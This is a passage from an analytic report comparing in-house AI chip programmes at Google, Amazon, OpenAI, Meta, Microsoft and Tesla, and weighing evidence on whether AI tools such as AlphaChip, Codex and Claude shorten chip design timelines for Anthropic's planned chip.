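Amazon expected to offer the first Trainium in 2021, but customers did not get general access until October 2022. It was Amazon's first chip for training, which needs higher-precision arithmetic than inference and fast links between many chips, so the team had more to learn than with a second inference chip.

Trainium4 was still changing a year after its announcement. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon set a goal of at least six times the computing performance of Trainium3. *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon raised the figure to ten times and gave the second half of 2027 as the launch date. An improvement that large is hard to get from a finished design, so Trainium4 was probably still a plan, well before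 tape-out, when Amazon announced it in December 2025.

On 1 December 2026, with its next generation still to come, Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that has fast memory on the die. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the new chip handles decode, the memory-limited phase that follows. So far, customers can use Trainium3SR only in a limited preview. Google split its eighth generation into separate chips for training and inference, and Amazon has now split inference between two chips. Both companies began with one chip for a broad task and specialised once they had enough demand for each part.

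In December 2025 Amazon also moved its chip team, Annapurna, out of AWS into a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The team began as a supplier to AWS and now has its own profit and loss account. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) links the move to Amazon's plan to start selling Trainium3 in 2027 to other companies for their own data centres.

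### When the chips reached frontier models

The histories give only partial readings for the four clocks, since neither company publishes tape-out dates as a rule.

| Clock | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Hire to tape-out | Unknown | Under five years, from the purchase of Annapurna to Inferentia |
| Design to tape-out | Well under 15 months for the first TPU | Unknown |
| Tape-out to production | Well under 15 months for the first TPU; 12–14 months estimated for the ninth generation | Unknown |
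| Production to a large share of frontier-model work | About seven years from the first TPU, or five from the first that could train | About six years from Inferentia, or three from the first Trainium |

The first time span measured for Amazon is only an upper limit on how long the team needed for Inferentia. The engineers were designing other chips during those years, and nobody outside Amazon knows when they started work on Inferentia.

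The last row depends on what counts as frontier work. Jouppi and colleagues measured Google's first TPU on six production programs, which they chose to represent 95% of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres. One came from AlphaGo, the system that beat a human champion at Go. AlphaGo was frontier AI in 2016, when the chip had been in service for little more than a year.

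Google took longer to use TPUs for large language models. It trained BERT, an influential but small language model, on TPUs in 2018. In 2022 it trained PaLM, with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 fourth-generation chips, and its Gemini models have relied on TPUs since the first version in 2023. TPUs can therefore reasonably be said to have handled a large share of Google's frontier training from 2022, though a case could be made for 2018.

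Amazon's equivalent moment came in October 2025, when it opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. By then, Amazon had sold access to the first Trainium for three years. Xie and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace how outside opinion of the chips changed. In December 2024, the firm thought Amazon was on a path to "eventually" offering competitive chips, systems and software. Two years later, with Trainium3 in use, it concluded that Amazon had "finally proven itself".

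Part of the delay arose because both companies began with an inference chip and could not train models on their own hardware until the next design arrived. Training a large model also requires thousands of chips that exchange data quickly and keep working when some fail. Google's first TPU was a single card in a server. The fourth generation could link 4,096 chips, and the 8t can link 9,600. Each company had to develop the network, cooling and software alongside the chip, and could find many of the faults only by running large jobs.

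The models also changed. Google designed its first two TPUs before June 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A chip designer in 2014 couldn't have planned for it. Anthropic has an advantage here because it knows Claude's current design and has a good idea of its next versions.

Amazon also had more difficulty than Google in finding a large workload for its chips. Google's management could decide to move the company's own models to TPUs, while Amazon had no frontier model of comparable size and depended on cloud customers, most of whom had written their software for Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, and the agreement made Anthropic a user of Trainium. This gave Amazon a customer with a very large workload and engineers willing to adapt it to a new chip. An experienced team was enough to produce working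 chips within five years, but the chips did not run frontier models until Anthropic began using them.

Anthropic's position is closer to Google's in 2013 than to Amazon's in 2015. It has a large workload of its own, and if its first chip is for inference, it could run Claude on it as soon as the hardware and software work, without waiting for customers to rewrite their programs. However, its established team is much smaller than the one Amazon bought, and the chip it needs is far more complex than Google's first.

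Google and Amazon both still use Nvidia's hardware alongside their own chips. Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs at the same event as new cloud servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and it connects both to the same kind of network. At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Both companies rent GPUs to customers who ask for them, so these purchases partly reflect customer demand rather than the capabilities of the in-house chips.

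## Programme histories: Meta and OpenAI, with delayed and cancelled projects elsewhere

OpenAI's programme is the closest precedent for Anthropic's. OpenAI had no chip business when it began hiring engineers, it relied on Broadcom for much of the implementation, and it says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Meta has been designing chips since 2020 and has changed its plans several times. Microsoft and Tesla had more trouble than either, and leaving them out would make in-house design look faster and safer than it has been.

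### OpenAI's nine months

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026 and described its nine-month development time in two ways. It first wrote that it had developed the chip "from design to production in nine months", but later in the announcement it counted the nine months from initial design to tape-out. The first version can't be right, because in June OpenAI had only engineering samples in a lab. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, repeats only the second.

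Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, so the nine months began around February 2025. Work on the chip was well under way by then. On 10 February 2025, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral put the in-house team at 40 people and said OpenAI would finalise the design in the next few months. OpenAI must therefore be counting the nine months from a later stage than the first design work.

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from OpenAI's talk at a chip engineering conference in August, reports roughly nine months from initial RTL (the first logic code) to tape-out. OpenAI's timeline slide began earlier, with an architecture concept in late 2024.

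Writing for SemiAnalysis, Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring for OpenAI's chip team in mid-2024. In July 2024, SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Chip Team Is Now Serious* described OpenAI's earlier chip plans as mostly talk and said that this had changed.

OpenAI's chip programme may have started even earlier, and Richard Ho's arrival is best treated as the earliest possible date. *OpenAI hires Google's Richard Ho to head new hardware department* (Oladimeji, 2023) reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had hired Ho, who now leads the programme. He had spent nearly nine years at Google, where he was one of the leaders of the TPU project, and then about a year at the photonic computing company Lightmatter, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI appoints former Google TPU leader as head of hardware*. His new job was to influence hardware partners' plans for data centre networks,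 racks and buildings, which is not chip design, but he also wrote on LinkedIn that he aimed to build teams that develop new chips.

| Starting point | Date | Months to tape-out | Months to planned first deployment (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hires a head of hardware | November 2023 | 24 | 37 |
| First hires for the chip team | Mid-2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About 12 | About 25 |
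| First logic code | About February 2025 | 9 | 22 |

OpenAI and SemiAnalysis therefore don't contradict each other. The 16 months run from hire to tape-out, and the nine cover a late portion of design, up to tape-out. Shan and colleagues confusingly describe their August test results as coming "just 9 months into the program". Those nine months run from tape-out to the tests, and the programme was about two years old by then.

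The start of design is hard to date. OpenAI told the conference that it had not worked from a complete specification. Engineers repeatedly measured and revised the design, making major changes up to the day they froze the logic code. Architecture and logic design must therefore have overlapped for months.

OpenAI may also have changed the chip's purpose. The sources in the February 2025 report called it "training-focused" and said it could both train and run models, though OpenAI would use it mainly for running them. Jalapeño is an inference chip. The sources may have described it badly, since their other details match Jalapeño's use of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, HBM and a systolic array (a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours). Or OpenAI may have reworked an earlier design and counted only the rework in its nine months. TechNode's version of the same reporting gave the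 first half of 2025 as the expected tape-out date, so the actual tape-out was at least four months late by that plan.

Outside estimates of normal development time use the earlier starting point. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analyst's commentary, describes 18–24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading accelerator. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says two to three years is usual. Both compare these figures with OpenAI's nine months, but measured from the same starting point, OpenAI took about 12 months, which is still six months to a year less than Futurum's figure for a fast project.

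It is less clear how much of that speed another company could reproduce. OpenAI gives part of the credit to its own AI models. Futurum gives a large part to Broadcom, which had spent a decade developing packaging methods for custom accelerators, much of it on Google's TPUs, and already had the network switches. Futurum expects a developer without such a partner to take closer to the usual time. Broadcom also sells to other customers, so Anthropic could buy much of the same help. Anthropic would still lack OpenAI's engineering team, although Clive Chan, who says he was the second hardware employee in OpenAI's chip programme, moved to Anthropic in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*.

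OpenAI's team was also small at this stage. TechPowerUp describes about 20 people led by Ho and Thomas Norrie, another former TPU engineer, with manufacturing capacity at TSMC already secured for a first chip in 2026. The team had doubled to 40 by February 2025. Anthropic had 15 people in November 2026, about five months after Chan arrived, which is not far behind that pace.

### Jalapeño after tape-out

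OpenAI's pace has been less exceptional since tape-out. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026. Nvidia thus needed about ten months for a stage that will take OpenAI at least 13 if it keeps to its plan. The gap isn't surprising, because Nvidia has done this many times and buys far more from TSMC, but it means OpenAI lost some of the time it had saved in design.

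The first chips probably came back in late May 2026, since Shan and colleagues counted three months of work on physical chips by 25 August. According to OpenAI's conference slide, its coding tool, Codex, was running in early 2026. The two dates are consistent only if Codex first ran on an emulator or OpenAI had a few chips earlier than SemiAnalysis thought.

OpenAI is unlikely to have ordered the revised version, B0, before June, when it had just begun testing A0. If manufacturing takes the usual six months, B0 chips will arrive between December 2026 and February 2027, unless OpenAI paid for faster manufacturing or changed only the chip's upper layers. A deployment before the end of 2026 would therefore probably use A0 chips, with B0 chips supplying the larger volumes in 2027.

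In August OpenAI again promised a first deployment by the end of 2026, with production qualification still under way. The partners have described its size differently. In OpenAI's June announcement, Broadcom's chief executive Hock Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres with Microsoft and other partners "beginning in 2026". Broadcom told Axios that the first chips should be in commercial use by the end of the year, and OpenAI added that the real volume would come in 2027. Shan and colleagues name 100 megawatts as the next goal and say that OpenAI will gather reliability data with data centre partners through January.

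OpenAI had not announced the start of deployment by early December. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that the company was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank. The site is near Austin, Texas, and would be the chip's first large-scale home, according to Faisal's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's report. If OpenAI is still negotiating over a building for its first large installation, any deployment in 2026 will be small, though a few racks in a partner's data centre would be enough to keep the promise.

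The planned 300-megawatt installation is still large. A Jalapeño system of 128 chips and their host computers draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts could power up to about 240,000 chips, about half the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon installed for Anthropic at Project Rainier. The installation would provide 3% of the 10 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI wants for its own chips by 2029.

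In February 2025 OpenAI was aiming for mass production in 2026. SemiAnalysis now expects most of the output at the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the first hires. In August OpenAI said its second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape, so it is already overlapping generations as Google does.

### Meta's MTIA chips

Meta began designing the first chip in its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) family in 2020. The company needed it for the ranking and recommendation models that decide which posts, videos and advertisements each Facebook and Instagram user sees.

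These models work differently from a language model. Much of their size is in tables that store a list of learned numbers for each item, such as a page, a video or an advertiser. To score one advertisement for one user, the chip looks up a few hundred scattered entries, combines them and passes the result through a fairly small neural network. Looking up an entry involves almost no multiplication, so a large GPU running such a model leaves idle much of the arithmetic hardware the customer paid for.

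That made recommendation a good first target. A modest chip could compete, and Meta's first two generations used LPDDR, the kind of memory found in phones, instead of scarce and expensive HBM. One chip, or a few on a card, could handle a request without a fast network connecting thousands of chips. Meta also knew the workload well, ran it at very large scale and earned most of its money from it. Large language models offered Meta few of these advantages in 2020. It had no chatbot to serve, and a chip for such models would have needed both HBM and a fast network.

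Meta's first attempt went badly. Reuters reported in April 2023 that Meta had tried an in-house inference chip in a small test, cancelled a wide rollout planned for 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. A month later Meta disclosed its first MTIA chip, which it said was designed in 2020. This was most likely the same chip or a close relative, since a 2020 design would have been ready for data centres in about 2022. If so, Meta had already cancelled the chip's main deployment before disclosing it.

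The second generation did better. When Meta announced it in April 2024, the chip was already serving recommendation models. Meta said it had gone from first silicon to production in 16 data centre regions in under nine months. Adding about six months at the foundry gives up to 15 months from tape-out to production. Meta thus had a custom chip doing its intended work about four years after starting its first design.

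In March 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had taped out its first in-house training chip and was testing it in a small deployment. Meta again planned to begin with recommendation models and move to generative AI later, and it hoped to train on its own chips by 2026. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had dropped its most advanced training chip after design difficulties and turned to a simpler one.

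In March 2026 Meta published a roadmap of four chips, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, planned about six months apart. It said the 300 was already training recommendation models, while the other three were mainly for running generative AI. So Meta reached its 2026 goal for recommendation models, and it is approaching large language models through inference, as OpenAI did. Releasing a chip every six months would be about twice Google's and Amazon's recent pace. But the names suggest that some of the chips are revisions of a common design, which take much less work than a new architecture.

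Meta planned to start manufacturing its next chip, code-named Iris, in September 2026, according to an internal memo seen by Reuters in July. Several other reports of the plan, including *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* (Wang, 2026), rely on the same memo. *Meta startet Produktion von neuem KI-Chip im September* (trend.at, 2026) reports that Iris completed six weeks of testing without major problems and that Meta declined to comment. *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (The News International, 2026) describes Iris as part of a four-generation plan, which is consistent with the March roadmap.

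It is not publicly known whether manufacturing began on time. Meta has reason to hurry because it plans to double its computing capacity to 14 gigawatts in 2027. CBINEWS's *Meta自研芯片Iris可能9月投产* (2026) reports that Iris will run ranking, recommendation and generative models, and will supplement but not fully replace Meta's Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

In the memo, "production" means that the foundry starts making chips in quantity. Manufacturing, packaging and installation would then take several months, so even if production started on time in September, Iris would run its first real workload in early 2027.

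By August 2026, Meta's MTIA chips had been doing recommendation work for more than two years, while OpenAI's chip had yet to serve a customer. Shan and colleagues judge that the AI chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft have not got "off the ground" despite running for much longer than OpenAI's. That was a fair description of Meta's progress with large language models, but it overlooks the recommendation work.

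### Delays at Microsoft and the end of Dojo

Microsoft reportedly started work on its Maia chips in 2019 and announced the first, Maia 100, in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover had delayed the next one, code-named Braga, by at least six months and pushed mass production from 2025 to 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner and an intended user of the chip, had asked for new features that made it unstable in simulations. Microsoft did not extend the deadline, and some teams lost a fifth of their members under the pressure. In the meantime Nvidia had released Blackwell, and people at Microsoft expected Braga to perform well below it. Microsoft introduced Braga as Maia 200 in January 2026, when it was already in use at a data centre in Iowa.

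Tesla's Dojo was a supercomputer for training the company's driving software, built around D1, a chip Tesla designed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spoke about the project in 2019, the company showed D1 in August 2021, and production of the computer began in July 2023. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered the team to disband. Its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving, and about 20 members had already gone to a start-up called DensityAI. Musk explained the decision by calling the second Dojo chip "an evolutionary dead end" compared with AI6, which Tesla was developing for cars and robots but could also use for training. The departures may have mattered as much, since Tesla would have needed those engineers to finish the second Dojo chip. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla would resume work on a third version.

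In these cases and in Meta's, a working chip was not enough because the alternatives kept improving. Meta's first chip ran in a test, Maia 100 reached data centres, and Tesla started production of Dojo. A company that takes three years to bring a chip from concept to data centre has to compete with GPUs that Nvidia had not announced when the project began. As Braga shows, adding features to keep up with newer models delays the chip, and during the delay Nvidia releases something better.

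OpenAI also made major changes late in Jalapeño's design, without any reported harm. It may have fared better than Microsoft because it made the changes before freezing the logic code, and because its own researchers were asking for them. Microsoft was designing partly for another company, whose requests it could not predict or easily refuse. Anthropic would avoid that problem because it would be designing for its own models.

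Staff losses are the greater danger for a team of Anthropic's size. The team has 15 people, with about two in each of its eight domains, so losing a fifth of them, or three people, could leave whole areas of the design without an experienced engineer. Other companies actively recruit such people, as OpenAI's loss of Chan to Anthropic and the Dojo team's losses to DensityAI show.

### All programmes on the four clocks

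A dash means that no figure is known. "Large share" refers to frontier-model work, so Meta's recommendation models do not count towards it.

| Programme | Hire to tape-out | Design to tape-out | Tape-out to production | Production to large share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | — | Well under 15 months (first TPU) | Well under 15 months (first TPU); 12–14 months (ninth generation, estimate) | 5–7 years |
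| Amazon | Under 5 years | — | — | 3–6 years |
| Meta | — | — | Up to about 15 months (second generation, estimate) | Not reached |
| OpenAI | 16 months, or 24 from the hiring of Ho | 9 months from first logic code, about 12 from concept | At least 13 months (planned) | Not started |
| Microsoft | Under 5 years | — | — | — |
| Tesla | — | — | About 2 years or more (D1) | Dojo ended first |
| Anthropic | Running since mid-2026 | — | — | — |

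The most useful measure of development time runs from the start of a programme to the first production use of its first successful chip, because it depends least on how a company defines "design". Google took 15 months for a far simpler chip. OpenAI plans to take about 29 months from its first chip hires. Meta took about four years, if its second generation counts as the first success, and Tesla took at least four. Amazon took just under five, though its engineers spent part of that time on other chips. Microsoft took about five to seven years, depending on whether Maia 100 or Maia 200 counts as its first success.

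The typical range is two and a half to five years, based on four programmes. This excludes Google's first TPU as too simple and Microsoft's programme as the slowest. The lower end is a plan that OpenAI has yet to fulfil, and the upper end is a maximum rather than a measured time. Only OpenAI's programme has reasonably well-established dates for both its first hires and its tape-out, so nobody can say with confidence how long each stage usually takes. The sample also favours success, since companies rarely announce a chip that they abandon before tape-out.

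Most figures for the stage after tape-out are close to a year, but they are plans or estimates, and D1 took about twice as long. The range of three to seven more years before a company's own chips handled a large share of its frontier work is based only on Google and Amazon. Both had to wait for large language models to exist, so a company starting now could be quicker.

If the range is counted from Chan's arrival in June 2026, Anthropic's first chip would enter production between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031. The earlier estimate of mid-2028 added OpenAI's 22 months to a design start in August 2026. Anthropic was still recruiting its engineers that month, so the end of 2028 is more realistic even at OpenAI's pace.

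## Evidence on whether AI shortens chip design

Anthropic's chip team of 15 can design a large accelerator only if Claude or the company's partners do much of the work. Nobody has published a measurement showing that AI made a whole chip project faster. The strongest evidence covers one step, placing large blocks on the die, where outsiders have timed Google's AlphaChip against engineers and conventional software. OpenAI has reported what its models did for Jalapeño, but without a comparison that would show the time saved, and Anthropic's engineers have given only an estimate.

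### How AlphaChip places blocks

A chip contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and standard cells, the small logic gates around them. During physical design, engineers decide where each macro goes. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which delay signals and waste power. A block with a hundred macros has too many possible arrangements to try all of them.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that scored well. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describe the same procedure:

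1. The software divides the area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. The network places the macros on the grid, one at a time.
3. A conventional algorithm positions the clusters around them.
4. The software calculates the cost of the layout, and the network adjusts itself to make the next one cheaper.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the cost is

$$W + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,C$$

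where $W$ stands for wire length, $D$ for how densely the components are packed, and $C$ for how crowded the wiring routes are. This is a quick substitute for the speed and power of the finished block, which take much longer to work out. The network gets no score until it has placed the last macro, so it can't easily tell which of its choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as inefficient for this reason: it needs many attempts to learn.

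AlphaChip, Google's chip-layout system, works faster on a new block if it has been pre-trained on others. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who all worked on AlphaChip at Google, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six.

In 2021 the AlphaChip team reported in *Nature* that its method produced chip layouts in under six hours, and that these matched or beat human engineers' layouts on every key measure, including power, performance and area. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium.

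### Which objections have been answered

Cheng and colleagues first tested AlphaChip on open chip designs in 2023. It did worse than human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that improves a layout through many small random changes. Goldie and colleagues objected that the test had left out essential parts of their method. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work in a revision current as of November 2025.

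| Objection from Goldie and colleagues | Change in the revision | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | Yes |
| Too little computing power | 256 processes gathering experience instead of 26, against Google's 512 | Largely, since Google's own guidance suggests that more would mainly save time |
| Training stopped too early | Up to twice the recommended number of iterations, with restarts | Yes, though some runs still failed |
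| Outdated manufacturing technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's version of Ariane | Partly, since none is a real TPU block |

The new results still don't favour AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in three manufacturing technologies each, and a commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases. Simulated annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own cost measure in six cases, although AlphaChip had smaller timing violations in six. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases that used larger designs. A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers' run on Google's version of Ariane had a lower cost than Google's own published run.

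The human experts took under 12 hours per layout and the Cadence program under two, while the pre-trained AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours. Google's recommended hardware would have been about 2.6 times faster, and the researchers let many runs go on longer than Google advises. With that hardware and shorter runs, AlphaChip might come close to the experts' times, but not to the Cadence program's.

The critics had objected that AlphaChip's wiring was up to 10% shorter when another program supplied initial positions for the components, but in the revised tests this made little difference. They still had grounds to doubt the cost measure. Its rank correlation with the final results, which would be 1 if both ordered the layouts identically, was 0.40 for wire length and below 0.1 for both measures of timing, so a network can lower the cost without making the chip faster.

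Igor Markov, who had co-written an unpublished Google study critical of AlphaChip, made more serious accusations in a 2024 review article in *Communications of the ACM*. Goldie and colleagues quote him as alleging selective reporting and probable leakage of test data into training. They reply that he gave no evidence for this and did not disclose that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also say that *Nature* investigated his concerns, found little that needed correcting, and published an addendum in September 2024. That largely answers the charge of misconduct, but it doesn't make the results reproducible. In November 2025, Cheng and colleagues still considered some of the code and data unavailable.

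Google's best evidence is a May 2020 test in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 blocks from its own TPU chips, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip had the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the TPU blocks are confidential. The result could be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings, since a network trained on TPU blocks may do well on similar blocks and worse on unfamiliar designs.

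Both sides also have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a company that uses AI to design chips, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

AlphaChip is evidently good enough for Google's TPU team, which has little reason to accept inferior layouts. But the blind test measured quality, not time, and placing macros is only one step in physical design. Google's yearly TPU releases don't show whether AI shortens chip design either, because they depend on developing several generations in parallel.

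### Logic design and verification

Since 2025, most new work has used language models to write and check the logic code. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, lists VerilogCoder, which writes logic code and traces errors through simulated signals, and Saarthi, whose creators call it the first AI formal verification engineer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes how benchmarks have become harder, moving from writing small modules to repairing bugs in whole code repositories and taking a design from specification to physical layout on a fixed budget. These benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, not how much sooner a company finishes a chip.

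Suppliers of chip design software report large time savings. Cadence claims up to tenfold productivity gains on selected tasks and describes one validation loop that shrank from five weeks to under a day. Synopsys claims its agents can produce validated logic code up to 50 times faster. Wang points out that the companies chose different tasks, baselines and standards for a finished result, so their figures cannot be combined to estimate the time saved on a whole chip.

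Wang also uses an invented example to explain why writing code faster may not speed up chip design. An engineer asks an AI to remove a delay in a buffer, a circuit that holds data until the next part of the chip is ready. The AI's version sends the "ready" signal one clock cycle later but has no room for data that may arrive in the meantime, so it loses data under heavy traffic. It passes a short test with light traffic, and if the AI also wrote the test, the test may be based on the same misunderstanding. Even a correct change can force the team to repeat its timing checks across the chip.

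Verification takes up so much of a chip project that AI has to speed it up, as well as the writing of logic, to shorten the project substantially. If writing logic takes a fifth of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the project becomes only 19% shorter.

### What OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño

OpenAI's Richard Ho co-authored the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of Jalapeño's vector units by 8% and that of its matrix engine by 10%. The AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the initial versions, though OpenAI did not specify the operating conditions.

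OpenAI's area savings don't show that AI shortened the design work, which could have taken less time than usual, the same time, or more. Smaller blocks let a company fit more chips on a wafer or more multipliers on a chip. If the matrix engine filled 30% of the die, for example, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the die. The savings were also measured against the first version of each block, which engineers normally improve on even without AI.

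OpenAI claims only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", while SiliconANGLE attributes the nine-month design to AI automation. Shan and colleagues also take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they mention generous spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team too. Nobody can separate these causes without a similar project that didn't use AI. OpenAI now has a team called AI for Chips, whose job listing *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* gives shorter design cycles as a goal but doesn't report any reduction so far.

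There is better evidence that AI shortens work on the software that runs on the chip. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, writes kernels for Jalapeño, some about 3,000 lines long. People were closely involved at first but less so later. When SemiAnalysis wanted to benchmark a DeepSeek model, OpenAI had no kernels for that model's form of attention, and Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, the chip's throughput more than doubled in some settings.

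Anthropic similarly claims that, for the AMD MI355X, a chip it buys, Claude reduced software work that could take up to 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The three days covered only prompt processing for one model, so the comparison overstates the saving.

Writing software faster doesn't shorten the time a foundry takes to make chips. Shan and colleagues consider Jalapeño's software proven and expect the remaining obstacles to be mostly in hardware, so Codex did more to prevent a delay than to bring deployment forward. Codex could help more after production starts, because an AI that can rewrite kernels in days would remove much of the software obstacle that slowed adoption of Amazon's Trainium.

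### Anthropic's estimate

In early November 2026, Anthropic's chip team said that Claude was already speeding up engineering and design work, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026). The article summarises a social media post about The Information's report on Anthropic's pitch to IPO investors. The claim that Claude does "a meaningful share of the heavy lifting" is 24/7 Wall St.'s own inference.

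Anthropic's engineers also estimated that Claude could shorten design time compared with the traditional processes at Nvidia and AMD. According to EconoTimes, the comparison rests on estimates of how those two companies work, not on measured times from equivalent projects. Anthropic hasn't finished a chip, so it can't know how long one takes with Claude, and it can't see its competitors' schedules directly. Nvidia also has its own AI design tools, and its GPUs must run many kinds of programs, so a simpler chip could be quicker to design even without Claude. Anthropic had an obvious reason to present the estimate favourably, because it was about to sell shares.

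Anthropic is more cautious in its job listings. It asks its chip engineers to help the team learn "what Claude can genuinely accelerate", which suggests it didn't yet know in August. In July, it had begun recruiting a researcher to make Claude better at chip design. That listing, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year, well above the range for Anthropic's chip engineers. The researcher will create tasks to train Claude in writing logic code, verification and physical design, and should have taken chips to tape-out before.

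The role also includes work on slow design tools and on "proxy rewards", which are quick substitutes for the result the engineers want. As with AlphaChip, Claude learns slowly if it has to wait for a full layout after every attempt, but if it learns from a rough score, it may get better at the score without designing better chips.

Anthropic's team of 15 might be too small even with a large productivity gain from AI. If Claude doubled everyone's output, the team would do the work of 30 people. OpenAI had 40 people nine months before tape-out, and they also had help from AI. Anthropic is still hiring, but at its present size the team would depend on Anthropic's partners at least as much as on Claude.

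### What halving the design time would save

Suppose AI halves the design stages, from architecture to tape-out, but not fabrication, packaging, bring-up or qualification. If design takes $D$ months of a programme lasting $T$ months, and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the programme becomes shorter by the fraction

$$\frac{D}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

OpenAI's timetable runs 29 months from the first chip hires to the planned first deployment. Halving the design time would reduce the total to 23 months, or by 21%. The table compares this with a programme whose design takes 24 months, the upper end of what Futurum considers fast, and with the fictional company whose first chip needed a revision.

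| Programme | Before design | Design | After tape-out | Total | Total with design halved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | 4 | 12 | 13 | 29 months | 23 months | 21% |
| The same with a longer design | 4 | 24 | 13 | 41 months | 29 months | 29% |
| Fictional company | 6 | 9 | 18 | 33 months | 28.5 months | 14% |

Making design twice as fast therefore shortens these programmes by between a seventh and a little under a third. Even if OpenAI had designed Jalapeño instantly, the programme would have taken 17 months.

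If Claude halved the 12 months OpenAI spent on design, Anthropic's first chip would enter production in May 2028 instead of November 2028, counting from Clive Chan's arrival in June 2026. AI had already shortened OpenAI's schedule, so Claude would have to provide a further gain. That is possible, because models have improved greatly since OpenAI finished its design in November 2025.

Wang's own calculation gives a central figure of 32% for a chip taken through to qualification, with a range of 14% to 50%. The calculation uses hypothetical inputs and assumes that design and verification take up 70% of the programme, whereas design took up about 40% of OpenAI's.

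AI is unlikely to speed up manufacturing nearly as much. Wang cites a 2021 industry figure of 14 to 20 weeks to make advanced wafers, not including packaging. AI has raised the output of factory equipment by 3–5% in some applications, but higher output doesn't necessarily mean that a particular chip is finished sooner.

The time after tape-out can also be longer than OpenAI's 13 months. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip's layouts for TPU v5e were taped out in August 2020 and those for Trillium in October 2022. Google released TPU v5e to customers in 2023, more than two years after tape-out, and Trillium in 2024, at least 14 months after, though it may have used both chips itself before then.

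AI could save more time by preventing a revision than by speeding up design, even if better verification added a few weeks before tape-out. The fictional company's corrected chip spent six months at the foundry, while halving its design time would save four and a half months. There is no sign yet that AI is reducing revisions across the industry. In the Siemens surveys, the share of projects that succeeded with their first version fell between 2024 and 2026, as suppliers were introducing AI agents, although chips also became more complex.

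## Measurements published by the chips' owners

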